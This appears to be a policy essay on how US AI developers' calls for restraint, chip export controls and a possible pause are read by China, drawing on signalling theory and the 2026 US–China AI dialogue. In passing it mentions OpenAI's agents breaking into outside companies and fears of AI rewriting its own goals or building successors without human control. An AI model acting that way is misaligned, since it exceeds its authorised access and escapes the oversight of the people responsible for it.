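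The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what governments look at when they judge an adversary's intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) covers Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the American view of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Drawing on tens of thousands of archival documents, she found that leaders and intelligence services in the same government relied on different evidence. Leaders trusted vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings, and gave more weight to evidence that fit their existing beliefs. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing Hitler would keep his word. Intelligence services judged intentions mainly by military strength, which it was their job to measure.

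An essay gives neither leaders nor intelligence services much evidence of intent. If Chinese institutions resemble the British and American ones she studied, Xi Jinping will judge American intentions largely by his three meetings with Trump in 2026, and his intelligence services will judge them by chips, data centres and new models. A delay in training would give those services something to measure, if they could detect it.

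A signal that requires sacrifice from the sender may still fail to persuade the people it is meant for. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran's concessions most persuaded the people who needed the least reassurance. Hawks, who already distrusted Iran, tended to dismiss the same evidence, so the two groups' views diverged further.

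Suppose a dove is 60% confident that a rival is cooperative and a hawk is 20% confident. The rival then does something that a cooperative state is three times as likely to do as an aggressive one. If both observers accept that ratio, the dove moves to 82% and the hawk to 43%. If the hawk instead thinks an aggressor would be just as likely to do it, he stays at 20%, and the gap between them grows from 40 points to 62. The experiments tested ordinary Americans, so Chinese officials may behave differently. But a developer hoping to reassure Beijing should probably expect its words to work best on those who already favour cooperation.

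### Concessions that an aggressor would avoid

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains how a state that wants only security can prove this to a suspicious rival. The state can offer a concession that is too large for an aggressor to offer, but safe enough that a cooperative state would survive if the rival took advantage of it. Kydd calls this costly reassurance.

Suppose a state gives up weapons worth *s*. There is a 60% chance that its rival responds with trust, which is worth 6 to the state, and a 40% chance that the rival takes advantage. An aggressor loses *s* either way, because it had planned to use the weapons. A cooperative state needed them only for defence, so it loses *s* only if the rival takes advantage. Each makes the concession if it expects to gain:

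Aggressor: 0.6 × 6 > *s*, so *s* must be below 3.6.

Cooperative state: 0.6 × 6 > 0.4*s*, so *s* must be below 9.

Cooperative and uncooperative states would both make a concession worth less than 3.6, so a concession that small doesn't show which kind of state is making it. A concession worth between 3.6 and 9 is reassuring because only a cooperative state would make it. Neither kind would make a larger concession because it would be too dangerous.

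Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade the West would have wanted those tanks, but one with no such plan could spare them because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack.

### China's reply to the September calls

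Anthropic's only immediate commitment in September was to admit evaluators. This gave China nothing, and an America seeking dominance could easily have let its companies make the same commitment, so by Kydd's standard Beijing had little reason to feel reassured.

Beijing responded two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

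The most widely repeated phrase from the reply is "Cold War playbook", but it is unclear who said it. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* attributes it to Beijing, and Alberto attributes it to Xi. Castillo and Chan don't include it in Guo's remarks. The Decoder had already used the same words in a headline about Amodei's June essay.

In the quoted remarks, Guo objects to confrontation and doesn't mention slower development. His reply also carried no commitment and was aimed partly at audiences in China and in countries that resent American power, so it doesn't show that Chinese leaders are unworried about AI. Castillo and Chan note that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

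Senior Chinese scientists rejected a slowdown more directly at a Hong Kong forum in early December. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked AI strategy institute, objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace.

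But Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting. Amodei's November outline is similar, since it would make companies disclose serious incidents and aims to stop AI from building its successors without human control. The two sides may therefore be closer on particular rules than on the word "slowdown", especially when an American company asks for one.

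### Asking for restraint and chip controls together

Amodei wants China to eventually join a global slowdown, but he also wants to deny it advanced chips. He asks for both because a larger lead would let American developers slow down for longer without Chinese ones overtaking them. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to gain "breathing room". Amodei also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's.

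In Beijing, asking China to slow down while calling for its chips to be cut off can look like a plan to keep China in second place, because an America that wanted dominance would gladly do both. Suppose an undecided Chinese official thinks a cooperative America would be 60% likely to produce both requests, and one seeking dominance 90% likely. Hearing them together should lower his confidence that America is cooperative from 50% to 40%, although the developers presumably want to raise it.

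A sincere American slowdown could hurt China. According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, Chinese policy analysts expect American politicians who slow their own companies to act to slow Chinese ones too, so that nobody can accuse them of handing China a victory. Chinese analysts also admit in private that the country's AI companies depend heavily on American computing power. If they are right about the politicians, then the more seriously Beijing takes Amodei's demand, the more it should worry about its supply of chips.

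Rivals can agree to limit the most dangerous part of a competition and continue the rest. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still negotiated limits on nuclear missiles. The Internet Governance Project (2026) therefore goes too far in calling it incoherent to seek global governance with a country while denying it semiconductors.

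Qian's objection is harder to answer. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and none had a clear answer. Without a number, a developer that promises to slow down once the lead is large enough can always say it is still too small. Amodei could make his position more informative by naming a sufficient lead, or by saying which chip controls he would give up in return for verifiable Chinese restraint. OpenAI, which backed the same three export bills, could do the same.

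### Whether a company can signal for its country

The day after Amodei's September essay, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has since said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations. A Chinese official who wants to know whether Washington would accept Amodei's proposal would therefore find a clear refusal and a vague hint to the contrary in Trump's statements, not in Amodei's.

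Foreign governments can still learn something about a developer and about American politics from its demands. If several large companies and the incoming House majority all want limits, Beijing may reasonably conclude that a later administration could accept them. CSET says that matching messages from public and private leaders can make commitments in AI more credible, but in 2026 their messages mostly did not match.

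Chinese observers may also see a company's power as part of the state's without seeing its restraint that way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program as part of American state power when it reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. They had some reason to, because the US government can buy what American companies build. It is much less clear that a promise by Google would restrain the government. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude showed Chinese officials that a company's refusal may not be final.

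Foreign governments can see from Anthropic's resistance that the company isn't simply an arm of the US government. But its two limits would do little to reassure them, because one protects only Americans and the other may lapse once Claude is reliable enough.

A speaker's history also affects how foreign governments interpret a demand. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a warning about losing control of superintelligence. In January 2025, when he ran the data company Scale AI, he had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. A Chinese reader who remembers the advertisement may well suspect that Wang wants restraint mainly for other people. Musk's three-word endorsement and Hassabis's cautious one gave foreign governments even less information, since neither contained an offer to China.

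### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The US and China have begun to discuss AI risk directly. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that chip export controls were not part of the discussion. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks.

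After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are nearly identical. The US government wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI", and expected the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November".

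Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

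Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency reported only that Xi had proposed working together to keep AI under human control. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but each side can describe it as it likes because no written statement records it.

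Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again and moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that the latest restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models. Guo used the phrase "technological iron curtain" on 4 December.

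By then the dialogue had produced an announced channel, an expected exchange on testing and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Free Press Journal describes the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Neither government has publicly offered to build AI more slowly, so it isn't yet known whether either would accept the developers' demands. A working incident channel would still be useful after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, and it would require much less trust than an agreement to limit the pace of development.

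### Proposals for credible restraint

A Chinese official might believe that America will slow down and still fear what it will do with powerful AI afterwards. Patell and Guest address that fear by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it an overwhelming military advantage. They think a rival that expected to be at America's mercy might attack first, although they aren't certain such an advantage is possible.

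They identify two obstacles. AI could make America so powerful that today's penalties for breaking a promise would no longer matter. America's intentions could also change, because new leaders may take office or the current ones may be tempted by their new power.

Of the four kinds of cost described earlier, they find sunk and instalment costs especially weak as signals here. In the example of Kydd's theory, trust was worth 6 to both kinds of state. Suppose it is worth 20 to an aggressor, because a trusting rival will leave it alone until its decisive weapon is ready. The aggressor will then make any concession worth less than 12 (0.6 × 20). A cooperative state still stops at 9, so it can't make any concession that an aggressor wouldn't also make.

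Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make an attack harder or more expensive later.

| Proposal | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave | The AI would refuse to help attack them | Training doesn't reliably produce obedience, and the owner can undo it |
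| Give Congress more say over first strikes | A president who broke the promise would pay a higher political price | A covert or very brief attack might escape the rules |
| Keep American AI chips in another country, for remote use | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The chips may be worth little compared with what the attack would gain |
| Build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | The United States couldn't use them to strike first | The technology is speculative |
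| Make important American assets lock or destroy themselves after a first strike | Attacking would automatically harm the attacker | The United States is very unlikely to agree |

They don't think any single near-term measure would be enough, but they think several together might be, particularly while rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible. A rival might only need to believe it will be safe until it catches up.

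Most of these steps are beyond a company's power, but a developer could add a rule on sovereignty to its own model specification and let outside evaluators test whether the model follows it. That would give Beijing some evidence of the developer's intentions, though the Pentagon could still buy a model without the rule from another developer. The rule would also address the fear of aggressive use, which pacing does not, because a country can build AI slowly and still use it aggressively.

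### What a pause would show China

Lifland proposes a pause partly to "signal seriousness to China". By Kydd's reasoning, a pause could be much more persuasive than an essay, because an America that planned to use its lead for dominance would give up part of what it wanted, while a cooperative America would lose less if China paused too.

Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Suppose American developers lead by eight months and pause for three. If Chinese developers carry on, the lead falls to five. The Americans would learn that China wasn't ready to reciprocate, but they might not recover the lost three months. An eight-month pause would give up the whole lead, so it wouldn't be safe enough to pass Kydd's test.

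Washington might try to make the pause safer by tightening chip controls at the same time. If the controls delayed Chinese developers by three months, the lead would stay at eight months. But the United States would then have given up nothing relative to China, so the pause would do little to reassure Beijing. Supporters of a pause meant to persuade China should admit that it would have to put some of the lead at risk.

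Chinese officials might also doubt the pause was meant for them. Hindustan Times describes the fight over AI companies as essentially a domestic American one, with China in a supporting role. If Congress imposed a pause because voters were angry, Beijing could conclude Washington had little choice. And an official who believed America was close to a decisive advantage might see a three-month pause as a way to lull China while giving up little, as Patell and Guest's argument implies.

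The best pause would probably be a short one with a published end date and a specific request to China. Its short, fixed length would limit the loss, and the request would make it harder for Beijing to treat the pause as purely domestic. It would still work only if China could confirm that American training had stopped. Anthropic's six-week delay falls far short of this, since Chinese officials can't observe it and the rest of the industry kept going.

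### When a demand is informative abroad

A public demand can tell a foreign government something useful about whether an agreement is possible if it meets four conditions:

- **Refusal costs its maker something.** When China rejected the September calls, Anthropic lost little. It could continue building, and China's refusal strengthened its case for chip controls. As with the disarmament proposals designed to fail, a foreign government should discount a demand whose maker benefits from hearing no.
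- **Acceptance binds its maker.** If Xi had accepted the September proposal the next day, neither Anthropic nor the United States would have had to slow down by any particular amount. A draft agreement with figures and dates would have committed them to more, and so would a federal law that took effect once China adopted matching limits.
- **Others can check compliance.** Embedded evaluators could help here, but China would have to trust people whom American companies had chosen and whose reports those companies could partly redact. Each country would probably need inspectors of its own, or some way to monitor the other's large data centres.
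- **The speaker can deliver its government.** Amodei can promise only what Anthropic will do. Congress could pass the law he wants, perhaps over a veto, but it can't negotiate with Xi on Trump's behalf.

Trump could meet the last condition better than any developer, though analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warn that changing politics in Washington may test the improvement in relations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that he and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Beijing would learn more about American intentions from even a written agreement on which AI incidents each country must report, and to whom, than it can from Amodei's essays.
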